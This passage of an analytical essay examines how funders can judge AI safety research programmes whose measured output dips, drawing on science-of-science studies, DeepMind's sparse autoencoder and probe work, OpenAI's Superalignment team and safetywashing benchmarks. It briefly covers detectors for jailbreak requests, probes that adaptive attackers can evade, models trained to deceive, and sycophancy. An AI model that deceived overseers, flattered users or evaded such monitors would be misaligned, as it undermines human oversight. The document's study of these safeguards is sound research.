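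Franzoni and Veugelers describe a chemistry study that covers failure more directly. Research on chemical relationships nobody had explored before was more likely to have a high impact but also more likely to fail. It failed often enough that researchers probably gained more from safer topics.

### The cost of entering a new topic

Some AI safety programmes, such as the Alignment Project, recruit many of their researchers from other fields. These newcomers' first results will probably be weaker than those they would have produced in their original fields.

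The main evidence that riskier research lowers measured output comes from *The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature. The study measured how far each new piece of research departed from its authors' earlier work and compared this with its later impact. Impact fell steeply as the distance grew, an effect called the "pivot penalty". The penalty held across fields, career stages, levels of productivity and kinds of funding, and it appears to have grown over time.

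The COVID-19 pandemic led many researchers to change topic for reasons unrelated to how well their old work was going, and Hill and colleagues found a penalty there too. This suggests that the penalty does not arise only because researchers change topic when their work is already going badly.

It is less clear that the penalty measures a real loss. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the data but thought the researchers had not sufficiently explored the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result. This is plausible given what Wang and colleagues found, since a newcomer's paper may take longer to reach readers. In any case, the penalty concerns the impact of each piece of research, so an overseer can't use it to predict how many fewer papers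 to expect.

Newcomers could still be worth supporting for occasional brilliant work, but *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found no sign that they produce it more often than others. Among people who changed discipline when they applied for a doctorate, those who enrolled were less likely to graduate than students who had stayed in their discipline, and no more likely to achieve exceptional publications or citations. Wang and colleagues do mention the physicist Leo Szilard, who moved into biology, as an example of the exceptional insight that outsiders can bring.

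Doctoral students are a hard case for changing fields, because they have not yet mastered one and so have little expertise to apply in another. A programme that recruits economists to apply what they already know, as the Alignment Project did with Bergemann and Morris, should lose less output than one that asks them to retrain as machine-learning engineers. Researchers seem to think a large change has serious drawbacks, judging by Myers's estimate of how much money it takes to persuade them to make one.

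How long this part of the dip lasts depends on whether the newcomers stay. If a programme keeps replacing them with people from other fields, each new group has to learn the work, and the programme's output may never catch up with that of one that kept its researchers.

### Work that nobody counts

Some of the time that seems lost during a dip in measured output goes into things that will be useful later. Economists have studied a similar problem in national statistics. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) tries to explain why productivity often seems to slow when a major new technology arrives, even though the technology eventually makes people more productive.

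Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a technology such as the computer is of little use until firms have reorganised themselves around it, which requires investment in things like new processes, products, business models and skills. When a firm spends a year retraining its staff, statisticians mostly record the wages but not the value of the new skills, so measured productivity growth is lower than actual growth. Years later the trained staff produce more, and statisticians record the extra output without counting the training as an input, so measured growth is higher than actual growth. On a graph, the fall and later rise form a rough J.

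The same thing could happen in a research team. Suppose ten people publish ten papers a year, then spend half their time for two years writing software to test AI models. They publish five papers in each of those years and 12 a year afterwards. Measured in papers per person, their productivity halves and then more than doubles. The initial fall reflects the time they invested in the software, which makes them only 20% more productive than they were before they started writing it. They need to use the software for five years to make up for the ten missing papers.

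The delay can be long. After allowing for uncounted investment related to computers and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity was 11.3% higher than official figures at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. So the gap was still growing decades after offices began to use computers, presumably in part because firms kept making such investments.

The J-curve applies to research programmes only by analogy, and the analogy is convenient for programme directors because it can excuse low output. A team that wastes two years also publishes less, and can also claim to have been building capacity. The J-curve explains why output might rise after a dip, but gives no reason to think that output will rise after a particular dip.

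Negative results are harder to value than software. Ke, Pan and Mao (2025), in *The geography of novel and atypical research*, argue that risky research leads to fewer papers partly because journals prefer positive findings. A failed project then adds nothing to the paper count, even if reporting it would have saved others from the same mistake. The obstacle that Beth Barnes found in debate experiments at OpenAI has shaped research on debate ever since, but many findings of this kind are never written up.

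This explains less than it might seem to. In the running example, about 40 risky projects fail each year from year 4. If one failure in ten, properly written up, spares another team a wasted year, that saves four years of a team's work, enough for about three safe results. That is useful, but it makes up for only a tenth of the 30 results the programme has permanently lost. An overseer could count the write-ups themselves, but then a programme that wrote up every project would produce 100 papers a year regardless of the quality of its research.

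### What researchers do with job security

Tenure gives many American academics a permanent job after several years of probation. It should make risky research more attractive, because a failed project can no longer easily end their career. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024) followed 12,611 academics in 15 disciplines who got tenure between 2012 and 2015, and compared each person's papers from the five years before tenure with those from the five years after.

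On average, researchers' publication rates rose until the year before tenure and then stayed close to that peak. Rates fell after tenure in business, economics, mathematics, sociology and political science, but stayed steady in the other ten disciplines, most of which rely on laboratories.

Papers published after tenure were more likely to combine earlier research in unusual ways. They were also less likely to be among the most cited 5% in their subfield and year, and the number of these highly cited papers fell too. This seems to be what an overseer should expect from riskier research in its first five years, although some of the novel papers may not have been recognised yet.

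New topics seem to have supported output instead of reducing it. About two thirds of the researchers took up at least one new topic after tenure, and almost all kept at least one old one. When Tripodi and colleagues counted only papers on old topics, output fell in every discipline. In the laboratory disciplines, papers on new topics made up for the fall. They also tended to have more impact than papers on old topics from the same period.

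This result is compatible with the pivot penalty. Tenured researchers choose when to take up a new topic, often when an old one has few good problems left, and they can keep working on the old one. The new topic may also be fairly close to what they already know. Tripodi and colleagues could compare the topics only for about 5,000 people who had published on a new one, so they left out anyone who tried and failed. These explanations suggest that a programme's measured output will fall less if it lets researchers add a risky project to their existing work than if it asks them to drop that work.

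The split between disciplines may matter too. A scientist with a laboratory has students and junior colleagues who need to publish, and grants to renew, so the lab's work continues even while the scientist pursues something uncertain. Mathematicians often have no such team or grants. Theoretical AI safety, including much of what Resolution and the Alignment Project support, is closer to mathematics and economics. If the pattern carries over, a move toward theory would lower measured output more than a move toward risky experiments.

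That is very uncertain. Tenure removes pressure as well as fear, and some mathematicians may publish less because they work less or do more teaching and administration. Tripodi and colleagues state clearly that their results are correlations. They found no comparable break in publication rates among similar people who had not got tenure, had moved to Europe or had joined government laboratories, so the break probably has something to do with tenure. But novelty rose without any obvious jump at tenure, so it is less certain that tenure caused the more exploratory work.

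### When novelty and output rise together

Riskier research doesn't necessarily lower output. The Howard Hughes investigators, for example, published more after their appointments. *A Quest for Knowledge* (Carnehl and Schneider, 2022) uses a mathematical model to show how more novel research can even have a better chance of success.

In the model, every possible research question is a point on a line, with similar questions close together. The answers form a jagged random curve, called a Brownian path, above the line. Researchers know the height of the curve at a few points and have to guess the rest. The further a question is from the nearest known answer, the more novel it is. Output is the probability that a researcher who takes on the question finds the answer.

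Known answers make it easier to guess the answers to nearby questions. Carnehl and Schneider illustrate this with proteins, whose shapes are hard to work out by experiment. Proteins with similar chemical sequences tend to have similar shapes, so each shape that biologists discover helps them predict others.

A question between two known answers is easier to answer than an equally novel question beyond all of them. Beyond the last known answer, the variance of a researcher's guess is proportional to the distance *d* from that answer. In a gap of length *L* between two known answers, the variance is proportional to *d*(*L* − *d*)/*L*, where *d* is the distance from either end, because the curve is fixed at both ends. A guess two units beyond the last known answer therefore has twice the variance of a guess in the middle of a gap four units long, although both questions are two units from the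 nearest known answer.

Researchers in the model also choose how hard to work. In a short gap between known answers, a question nearer the middle is more valuable to answer and only slightly more difficult. The researcher therefore works harder on it, and the extra effort more than makes up for the added difficulty, so the chance of success rises with novelty. In a longer gap, the chance of success falls at first as the researcher moves away from a known answer, then rises again toward the middle. Beyond the last known answer, more novelty always lowers the chance of success.

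This suggests that some kinds of exploratory safety research should cause a smaller dip in measured output than others. A project that connects an established theory of incentives with existing methods for controlling AI lies roughly between two bodies of knowledge. A guarantee about systems far more capable than any that exist is probably beyond the last known answer. But nobody can measure these distances in practice, and a gap that looks small may turn out to be large.

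The model also leaves out time. A researcher who works harder on a more valuable question may have a better chance of answering it but take twice as long, so the number of answers per year could still fall.

A dip in output may have benefits that an overseer will miss by looking only at the programme's own results. Carnehl and Schneider define a moonshot as research on a question more novel than the one that would bring the most immediate benefit. The answer is of little use at first because it is too far from what people already know. But it creates a gap between itself and existing knowledge, and later researchers who work in that gap are more likely to succeed. In the model, moonshots are worthwhile if the funder is patient and research is neither very cheap nor very expensive.

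Many of the researchers who follow up on a successful moonshot will have other funders, so the programme that paid for it could have a permanently low output count while raising everyone else's.

### Fewer papers from safer research

A fall in output is not good evidence that research has become riskier. Lerchenmueller (2018), in *Does more money lead to more innovation?*, found that when the NIH's budget doubled around the turn of the century, scientists produced less and their work became less novel.

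Lerchenmueller studied 14,547 scientists. He compared those who won their first major NIH grant before the funding increase with similar scientists who had not yet won one. He then made the same comparison for scientists who won their first grant toward the end of the increase. If the extra money had helped, the later winners should have gained more from their grants than the earlier ones.

| Change in what a first grant achieved | As the NIH budget grew | Also allowing for larger grants |
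|---|---|---|
| Papers within five years | 14% fewer | 20% fewer |
| Citations to those papers | 16% fewer | 21% fewer |
| Novelty | 9% lower | 10% lower |

He attributes the decline to a change in strategy among the best scientists. A proposal has to stand out when grants are scarce, but once they are plentiful, a good scientist can win one with a solid but unremarkable project. In line with this, the decline was 1.7 to 3 times larger among the most capable fifth of scientists than among the rest.

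The explanation fits the fall in novelty better than the fall in papers, since safe projects should produce papers more reliably. Some of the apparent decline might also reflect gains in the comparison group. If scientists without a major grant also benefited from the larger budget, the winners' advantage would shrink even if their own work were as good as before. Lerchenmueller found little sign that the NIH had started to choose worse projects, but changes in who gets funded are hard to rule out when a budget doubles. The exact percentages warrant caution because they come from a working paper on biomedical research.

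The possibility still matters for AI safety, where funding has been growing faster than the NIH's did. Coefficient Giving's commitments alone were on track to almost triple in 2026, and there were too few researchers for all the promising projects. If its grantees produce fewer papers per grant over the next few years, it may be because they are taking more risks, facing less competition for funding, or both.

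Output can also rise as research becomes more cautious. In a study published in Nature in January 2026 and described in FQxI's *Risky Business*, James Evans of the University of Chicago and colleagues analysed 41 million papers, using a language model to identify those produced with the help of AI. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many articles as other researchers, but the AI tools favoured established fields over new ideas. Productive researchers may have been quicker to adopt AI, so the tools needn't have caused the whole difference in output.

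Even a much smaller effect could hide a dip. In the running example, AI tools that raised the number of results per project by 60% would bring the count from year 4 onward back to 80, instead of 50. The overseer would see a brief fall and a full recovery, although the programme would still produce far fewer results than if it had used the same tools on safe projects.

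## Can an overseer tell a productive dip from a failing programme?

The number of results may fall because researchers have become bolder or because they have stopped trying. To tell a productive dip from a failing programme, an overseer needs to know whether the researchers are working hard and whether their idea is sound, and can't learn either from a count of results.

### Boldness or idleness

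*Rationalizing risk aversion in science* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2024) uses a mathematical model to show why hidden effort makes researchers cautious. A scientist in the model chooses how hard to work and how risky a project to take on. The people who hand out jobs, money and prestige see only whether the scientist publishes something and how valuable it is.

In one worked example, effort *e* and risk *r* each range from 0 to 1. The chance of a publishable result is *e*(1 − *r*), and the average value of a publishable result is *r*, so riskier projects fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. The table applies these formulas to three imaginary scientists.

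| Scientist | Effort | Risk | Chance of nothing to publish | Average value produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working and cautious | 1 | 0.2 | 20% | 0.16 |
| Hard-working and bold | 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Idle and cautious | 0.5 | 0.2 | 60% | 0.08 |

The bold scientist produces about three times as much value as the idle one but fails almost as often. A failure suggests either boldness or a lack of effort, so a funder who sees only the failure can't tell which scientist it is paying. If the funder rewards publications to discourage idleness, it also penalises the bold scientist, and hard-working scientists protect themselves by choosing safer projects.

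Funders could restore the incentive by paying a great deal for major discoveries and very little for minor ones. This would achieve the highest possible average value in the example, 0.25 per scientist, but many scientists would earn almost nothing for an honest attempt. Gross and Bergstrom argue that the scientific community largely sets its own rewards and prefers to spread them more evenly. Under that more even split, average value falls to about 0.203, 19% below the maximum.

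The distortion disappears if the funder can see effort, even if it still can't see risk. It can pay everyone who does the work the same amount whatever they find, which leaves nobody with a reason to avoid a risky project. (Manso's contract, with its small payment for early failure, is for a funder who can't see this.)

An overseer's distance from the work therefore matters a great deal. A research manager at an AI company can see how hard a team works, but a minister mostly can't. Curry suggests in *Can scientific productivity be optimized?* that managers in research organisations could track effort and perhaps reward it directly. He adds that failure can come from incompetence. Watching people work is a weaker check on incompetence, because an incompetent team may work very hard.

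The model simplifies by assuming that scientists are all alike and each attempt a single project, whereas an overseer can look at many projects and a team's history. But caution can spread even if nobody responds to incentives. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) simulates a scientific community in which labs that win more credit become more common. If risky projects are hard to fund and publish, the labs that attempt them win less credit and can be replaced by cautious ones. An overseer who closed every programme whose output dipped might have the same effect on AI safety research.

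### What three silent years show

Suppose an overseer knows that a team is working hard but doubts its research agenda. She gives the agenda a 30% chance of being sound. A sound agenda yields a major result in 10% of years, and an unsound one never does. Three years pass without a major result.

If the agenda is sound, the chance of three such years is 0.9³, or about 73%. If it is unsound, they are certain. Bayes' rule, which weighs each explanation by how well it predicted the evidence, gives the new probability that the agenda is sound:

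(0.3 × 0.729) / (0.3 × 0.729 + 0.7 × 1) ≈ 0.24

Three silent years have lowered her estimate only from 30% to 24%, which would rarely justify a different decision.

She can learn more from a milestone. Suppose sound agendas pass it 70% of the time and unsound ones 20% of the time. A pass raises her estimate from 30% to 60%, and a failure lowers it to about 14%. It would take more than nine years without a major result to lower her estimate that far.

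Other milestones would be much less useful, as the table shows for the same starting estimate of 30%.

| Milestone | Sound agendas that pass | Unsound agendas that pass | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| Well chosen | 70% | 20% | 60% | 14% |
| Breakthrough | 10% | 1% | 81% | 28% |
| Depends on progress elsewhere | 70% | 70% | 30% | 30% |

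Missing the breakthrough milestone is weak evidence against an agenda, even though the milestone sounds the most rigorous, because sound agendas usually miss it too. An overseer who would cancel the agenda only below 20% could never cancel it for missing this milestone. Missing the easy milestone could lead her to cancel, but only 8.5% of agendas would miss it. The last row describes the danger ARIA avoided when it cancelled Safeguarded AI's machine-learning grant.

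A milestone is informative when supporters and critics of the agenda expect different results. An overseer can test this by asking one of each to write down their predictions before the work starts. If the predictions match, she should choose another milestone. The critic is important because a team tends to prefer a milestone it would pass even if its central idea were wrong.

Even the well-chosen milestone leads to mistakes. An overseer who cancels an agenda after one failure loses 30% of sound agendas and keeps 20% of unsound ones. If she waits for a second, independent failure, she loses 9% of sound agendas but keeps 36% of unsound ones. Waiting makes sense if a sound agenda is worth far more than the cost of continuing an unsound one.

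### The test that sparse autoencoders failed

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, recently had to make this kind of decision about its own research on sparse autoencoders, in which it had invested heavily. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, which people can't read directly. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that describes each list as a combination of a few entries from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the list from them. Researchers hoped each entry would stand for a concept people recognise, so that they could see which concepts a model was using and perhaps catch it deceiving them.

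An early Google DeepMind progress update listed the team's two main goals as applying the method to larger models and doing more basic science on it. The team measured progress by how accurately the dictionary rebuilt the activations when it could use only a few entries. Accuracy improved, but nobody knew what level would be enough. The team later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had learned little from this in the first six months about whether the method would deliver. The measure resembled the easy milestone, because researchers could improve the score whether or not the central idea was sound.

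In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on the same team published a harder test, in which they tried to detect whether a user's request to a model was harmful. Some requests included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to do things it should refuse, and the final test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. The team compared a detector built from a few dictionary entries with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations. They predicted that the dictionary-based detector would cope better with new jailbreaks because it would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data.

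The opposite happened. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the 3,850 examples in the final test. A detector that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit the training examples. With about 20 entries, it did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Training the dictionary further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues found this disheartening but not enough to change direction on its own. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have failed. Alternatively, the idea may be good and the current dictionaries poor. But other groups were reporting similarly disappointing results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even on several tasks where the autoencoders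 had first looked promising.

Several weak results can add up to strong evidence. Suppose a useful method would fail any one such test 60% of the time and a useless method 90% of the time. An overseer who initially gave the method a 50% chance of being useful would lower that to only 40% after one failure, but to about 16% after four. This calculation assumes that the tests are independent. The tests here were not entirely independent, because Rajamanoharan and the DeepMind team's leader, Neel Nanda, worked on both of the papers described.

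The team stopped giving priority to fundamental research on sparse autoencoders and turned to questions such as how training changes a model and what happens inside models deliberately trained to deceive. Nanda (2025) explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that the team also changed how it judges projects. It now wants each project to have a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that stands in for a problem with future ones. Success on a good proxy task would persuade the team that it had made progress. That standard is close to requiring that sound and unsound ideas get different scores.

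Exploratory projects can start without a proxy task, but the DeepMind team aims to see early signs of progress within two weeks and recommends extending the deadline no more than once. Two weeks is very short, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* itself describes a project that would have missed the deadline. A group working with Jack Lindsey of Anthropic spent a month or two on a vague question about the "Assistant" character that chatbots adopt before finding a pattern of activations that seemed to correspond to that character. The DeepMind team thinks Lindsey can work under looser rules because he has early access to new models and unusually good judgement.

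One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and thought that demanding such an explanation steers people away from important discoveries. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this kind of testing preserves work that beats simple methods, which may not be the work that produces understanding.

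The critics are right that a sound but slow idea would often fail a two-week test, so a failure is weak evidence against the idea. The rule may still be sensible for a team with many quick experiments to choose from, but it would be a poor one for Resolution, whose researchers may need months to find out whether a proof is possible.

### When a negative result is good work

A careful negative result can help a funder tell whether a scientist who failed was bold or idle, which Gross and Bergstrom's funder can't do. Suppose a funder thinks a scientist is equally likely to be the bold one or the idle one in the table above. If she fails, the chance that she is the bold one falls to about 45%. Suppose also that a bold scientist who fails writes a rigorous account of the failure 60% of the time, and an idle one 5%. If the funder receives such an account, the chance that she is bold rises to 91%.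 If not, it falls to 26%.

Curry objects that the model assigns no scientific value to a null result. The negative sparse autoencoder results may have saved the field some wasted work, since Smith and colleagues speculated that researchers had put too much into the method. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports another set of negative results, in which promising findings kept disappearing whenever the researchers looked for a strong rival method. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to outperform the alternatives, but concluded that "a rigorous negative is still an important contribution".

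An overseer can check several features of a negative result without being an expert. Smith and colleagues, for example, made a prediction that could fail and compared their method with a strong alternative. They also reported facts in favour of the method they were giving up. They had used sparse autoencoders to discover that only the harmless examples in their data contained questions. Fixing this flaw probably also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to sparse autoencoders.

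Despite this decision, an overseer who counted releases might have thought that this line of research was thriving. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* announced a large collection of tools for studying the company's Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that the collection has sparse autoencoders for every layer of ten models, and that the team had stopped prioritising fundamental research on sparse autoencoders.

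The rival method turned out to be useful. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyber-attacks. Their best probes were about as accurate as asking a language model to judge each request, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The findings informed safeguards that Google has put into Gemini, its main AI model.

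The negative result was at most part of the reason for this, because other researchers were already studying probes. The nearly perfect score in the earlier test also didn't show that probes were ready to use. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short requests worked badly on long ones until the team changed the design, and that even the improved probes did little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

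János Kramár, Arthur Conmy, Rohin Shah and Neel Nanda worked on both the sparse autoencoder tests and the Gemini probes. If Google had closed the team when it lost confidence in the agenda, it would have lost people who went on to do useful work. An overseer should therefore judge a team and its agenda separately. The agenda did badly in 2025, but the way the team handled this is evidence that it was a good team.

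### What outsiders could see of Superalignment

OpenAI's Superalignment team is much harder to judge from outside. *Introducing Superalignment* (OpenAI, July 2023) announced that the team would try, within four years, to solve the central technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI warned that success was not guaranteed and planned to share more of its roadmap later. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches new team to tackle superintelligence alignment*, the team's first aim was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, with most of the four years left.

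The goal had a date, unlike the Alignment Project's two research questions. But it was a breakthrough milestone due in 2027, and with the figures used earlier, a year without a major result would lower an overseer's estimate only from 30% to 28%. Outsiders needed earlier milestones with dates, and the announcement set none.

OpenAI promised to give the work 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, called this the largest investment in alignment ever made, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). To check the promise, an outsider would have needed to know how much computing power OpenAI had and how much the team received. The promised amount was also fixed, so if OpenAI's total computing power later quadrupled, that amount would be only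 5% of the total.

The team's closure is poor evidence about its research. A company might dissolve a team because its ideas have failed, because its leaders have left, or because managers want the computing power for products. If the last two reasons are just as likely when the research is sound, an outsider should lower their opinion of the research only a little. The closure is better evidence that a company can abandon a four-year commitment early without giving outsiders a way to judge the decision.

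Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* found no named successor to Superalignment and no public alignment agenda at OpenAI. It listed 13 outputs from several other safety teams at the company, so safety research had continued. But those outputs don't show whether anyone at OpenAI was still pursuing the four-year goal.

Google DeepMind's team made its change of direction much easier to assess by publishing the test, the scores and its reasons, so critics could argue with the decision in detail. One longtime sceptic of this kind of research thanked Nanda for writing about the change, because "Most people pivot quietly".

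### Money that depends on hiring

Coefficient Giving can see far more of Resolution's work than outsiders could see of Superalignment, but it tied the last $52 million of its grant to hiring and computing needs, not to a research milestone.

Resolution says it will use the grant to make progress on alignment or to find evidence and obstacles that show why it is hard. If the $52 million depended on working proofs, its researchers would have a reason to avoid the hardest problems or play down obstacles they found. Staff and computing power are also likely to limit the work in its first years, and a funder can check both within months. It would make little sense to pay for researchers Resolution couldn't recruit.

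Hiring may be weak evidence about the agenda, since strong researchers with other offers will probably examine it before they join. But Resolution pays much more than universities and nonprofits usually do, so some people may join mainly for the salary. Computing needs are even less informative, because a team may need more computing power when its experiments are working or when they keep failing, and the team knows best how much it needs.

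The main argument against these conditions is that Resolution could meet both while its research goes badly. By then it would have more staff, which would make it harder to close.

A rough calculation shows what Coefficient Giving might gain from a research condition. Suppose it released the $52 million only if Resolution passed the well-chosen milestone from the earlier table, and suppose the agenda has a 30% chance of being sound. There would be a 56% chance that Coefficient Giving rightly withheld the money from an unsound agenda, and a 9% chance that it wrongly withheld it from a sound one. If money spent on an unsound agenda achieves nothing, releasing it without the milestone is better only if spending it on a sound agenda would be worth more than about $376 million, roughly seven times the cost.

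A funder that looks for rare large successes could easily believe this about research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Waiting for the milestone would also delay hiring, which is a serious drawback if such systems are only a few years away. So the case for the current conditions is fairly strong if Coefficient Giving expects that much from success, but weak otherwise.

Coefficient Giving could also use milestones without attaching money to them. Each of Resolution's teams could say in advance what finding would make it abandon its approach, and outside mathematicians could review its progress after a year. The reviewers would treat either a proof or a well-documented obstacle as good work, and ask only teams with neither for an explanation. This would test the researchers' effort and skill without rewarding them for reaching a particular answer. To judge whether an approach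 was sound, Coefficient Giving would still have to consider how serious the obstacles were.

Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, but Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown success with research that AI systems partly automate. If nobody agrees beforehand on what would count as success, Resolution will be able to choose its evidence after seeing the results.

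## Do the usual measures track safety?

Agreeing on a measure in advance helps only if the measure is related to safety. Overseers mostly choose among paper counts, citation counts, benchmark scores and adoption by AI developers. All of these can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the risk from AI, and this is more likely when a programme moves toward exploratory research.

### Which papers count as safety research

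A count of published papers measures work that researchers finished and that reviewers usually approved. That approval depends partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). A small programme's output can therefore fall by chance. A programme that submits 20 papers a year, each with a 25% chance of acceptance, will publish five on average, but three or fewer in about 23% of years.

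Counting safety papers across a whole field requires deciding which papers are about safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) does this for a public almanac of research trends. It worked with analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, to define AI safety research as work on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. Staff used this definition to label articles by hand. ETO wrote rules based on keywords and other clues, kept those that were right at least 74% of the time, and used them to label more articles automatically. It then trained a classifier on these labels and ran it on the English-language AI articles in its database.

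A safety paper can drop out of the count at two points. If the database doesn't list it as an AI article, ETO never runs the classifier on it. If it is listed, the definition may still exclude it. ETO leaves out research agendas, theoretical work on what fairness or ethics should mean, and articles whose relevance to AI is unclear. An article whose main contribution is to reframe a problem is also less likely to qualify.

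These rules are sensible for tracking an established field, but exploratory projects often produce new questions and reframed problems first, and these may fall outside the rules. Mathematics is especially likely to be left out. According to Resolution, one line of alignment research has generated conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers, that specialists elsewhere in that field may be able to settle. A paper that settled one could contribute directly to AI safety without mentioning AI. Similarly, if Bergemann and Morris prove a general theorem about incentives and publish it in an economics journal, ETO might not count it.

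Classification alone can make a programme's measured output dip. Suppose a programme publishes 100 papers a year, and a classifier recognises 90% of its machine-learning papers as AI safety but only 40% of its papers in mathematics and economics. If the programme raises the share of mathematics and economics papers from 10% to 50%, its count of safety papers falls from 85 to 65, even though it publishes as many papers as before.

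The count can also be too high. ETO's deliberately broad definition includes work on bias and on how people use computers, which may have little to do with the risks a particular programme exists to reduce. ETO advises readers to treat its numbers as estimates. An overseer can avoid the problem by counting papers that acknowledge the programme's funding, whatever their subject. But researchers can easily add an acknowledgement, so the programme may have contributed very little to some of those papers.

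### How the measure can decide the verdict

Citations show that other researchers found a paper useful, or at least worth mentioning. Wang and colleagues found that citations to exploratory work tend to come late and from other fields. Citations also measure influence on researchers, whereas a safety programme exists to change what happens with AI systems.

Medicine has a similar gap between research and its purpose, and *Comparing the outputs of intramural and extramural grants*, by Zheng, Yang and colleagues, shows how much it can matter. The NIH employs scientists in its own laboratories and gives grants to universities and other institutions. Its in-house scientists don't apply for grants, but outside boards review their past work, usually every four years. The study compared 1,594 in-house projects with 97,054 external ones that started between 2009 and 2019, using 621,138 papers that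 acknowledged them.

The NIH's external grants produced more papers and citations per dollar than its in-house research. The in-house research was more cost-effective at producing work that clinical articles later cited, which is closer to the NIH's goal of improving health. An overseer would therefore have had reason to move money out of the NIH's laboratories if they counted papers, but into them if they counted clinical citations.

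These results are adjusted for differences in topic and in the lead scientist's previous work. Without that adjustment, external grants were more cost-effective in most comparisons, so the finding about clinical influence depends on the adjustment as well as the measure. But several checks supported it. The pattern was the same when Zheng and colleagues matched each in-house project with its most similar external one. In-house research looked even better when they added an estimate of the research costs that universities pay because the NIH doesn't cover them.

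The in-house scientists' longer projects were less focused on people than the external ones, which counts against the obvious explanation that in-house scientists study patients more and cells less. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the NIH may hire scientists whose interests already match its mission, but they did not test this.

A clinical citation is still only a proxy, because a doctor can cite a paper without any patient benefiting. It also typically takes about seven years to appear. Even if someone built an equivalent for AI safety, such as citations in the documents that developers publish about their models, an overseer could hardly wait that long. Zheng and colleagues also used a machine-learning prediction of whether clinical articles would cite a paper, which gives an earlier signal. A similar tool for AI safety would need a long record of the research that developers had used,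 and developers don't publish one.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

Benchmarks give results sooner than citations and test the AI models directly. But a model's score on a safety benchmark may rise only because the model has become more capable overall. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens. The title is their term for presenting capability gains as safety progress.

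They started with the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions. After putting the tests on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant a safer model, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. This correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

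| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 89% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike when making decisions | 33% |
| GCG | It resists a type of automated jailbreak | −28% |
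| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Two tests of general ability typically had a correlation of 67.5%, so the benchmarks in the top three rows added little information beyond an ordinary ability test. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability. In the last two rows, by contrast, more capable models were less safe.

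The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of benchmark. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models because it also measures accuracy. Another measure, which isolates the gap between confidence and accuracy, had a correlation of only 20.1% on the same questions. A company that reported the Brier score could claim better calibration just by releasing a larger model.

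A high correlation doesn't make a benchmark worthless. Truthfulness may matter a great deal for safety and still improve as models become more capable, in which case a safety funder should probably spend its money on something that won't improve on its own. The correlations also come from comparing different models. If researchers keep the model the same and change only how they train it, a higher score on ETHICS may well be due to their method. Ren and colleagues accept this but think researchers tend to abandon such precautions once a benchmark becomes popular. They list grant applications as one cause of safetywashing, since researchers who want safety funding have a reason to describe capability work as safety work.

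These correlations are fairly rough estimates. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 30% is compatible with a true one from about −10% to 60%, and the real uncertainty is greater because some of the models are closely related. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and Ren and colleagues recommended checking the correlations again as training methods changed.

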